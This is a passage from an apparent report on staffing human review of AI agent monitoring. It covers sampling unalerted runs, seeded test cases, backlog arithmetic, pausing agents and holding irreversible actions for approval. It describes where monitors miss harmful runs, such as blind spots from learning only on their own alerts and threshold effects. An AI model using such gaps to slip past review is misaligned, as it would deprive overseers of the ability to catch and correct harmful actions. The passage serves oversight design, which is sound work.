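If reviewers spend all their time on alerts, they can't find out what the monitor misses. Suppose the developer with two thresholds employs six reviewers a day instead of the minimum of five. Together they have 36 hours, and the 152 alerts take about 25. If they set aside a tenth of the 36 hours for sampling, they can also read about 21 runs a day that raised no alert.

I would spend most of that time on runs just below each threshold and on second readings of closed alerts, and the rest on a few runs chosen at random from everything else. Reviewers should also read some of the alerts that the AI reader would have closed. This tests the AI reader, and it follows Reid and colleagues' recommendation to keep some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

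Sampling can improve the monitor too. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media platforms that train their software on human decisions. Those decisions arrive late when the review queue is long. The software also learns only from the posts it sends to reviewers, so it may never learn to detect a kind of harmful post that it wrongly classifies as safe. A monitor that learns only from its own alerts would have the same blind spot.

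The remaining seven hours a day are reserved for surges in alerts. On quiet days, reviewers can use them to read extra samples, which can be postponed when more alerts come in. But managers should protect the basic 21 samples even during a surge. Otherwise, a team that is always busy will never sample anything, and that team is the most likely to be missing something.

### When to slow the agents

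A cap on each reviewer's workload protects the reviewer but doesn't shrink the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, gives the arithmetic:

tomorrow's backlog = max(0, today's backlog + new review work − review capacity)

If new work exceeds capacity every day, the backlog grows indefinitely. The only remedies are more capacity or less new work.

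Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and each level of risk. When the workload exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to add delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. New reviewers need training, so delays and pauses are the realistic choices in the first days of a surge. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, cut off its access to a tool and undo its actions.

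The developer should decide in advance when to slow its agents, for example when a high-risk alert has waited more than 30 minutes or when reviewers catch fewer than 80% of seeded cases. The seeded cases matter because a team can keep its queue short by reading carelessly. Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how long people spend on each item and how often they overrule the system, which could give an earlier warning.

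Pausing low-priority agents is the least disruptive choice, but it may not free up much time. In the example with two thresholds, the 5,000 high-risk runs produce 55 alerts a day. The developer would have to pause about 53,000 low-risk runs to remove as many alerts. Pausing the high-risk runs would also remove six of the 10 harmful runs.

Some high-risk work, such as fixing a fault in a live product, will be too valuable to stop. The developer could let agents continue this work but hold each irreversible action until a reviewer approves it. An agent could write and test the fix, then wait for approval before installing it. If reviewers fell behind, agents would wait longer for approval, so their work would slow down automatically.

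This will be unpopular with people waiting for the work, and raising the threshold will look like an easier way to clear the backlog. That may sometimes be the right decision, but the developer should first recalculate how many harmful runs it expects to miss, and whoever set the original limit should have to approve the new one.
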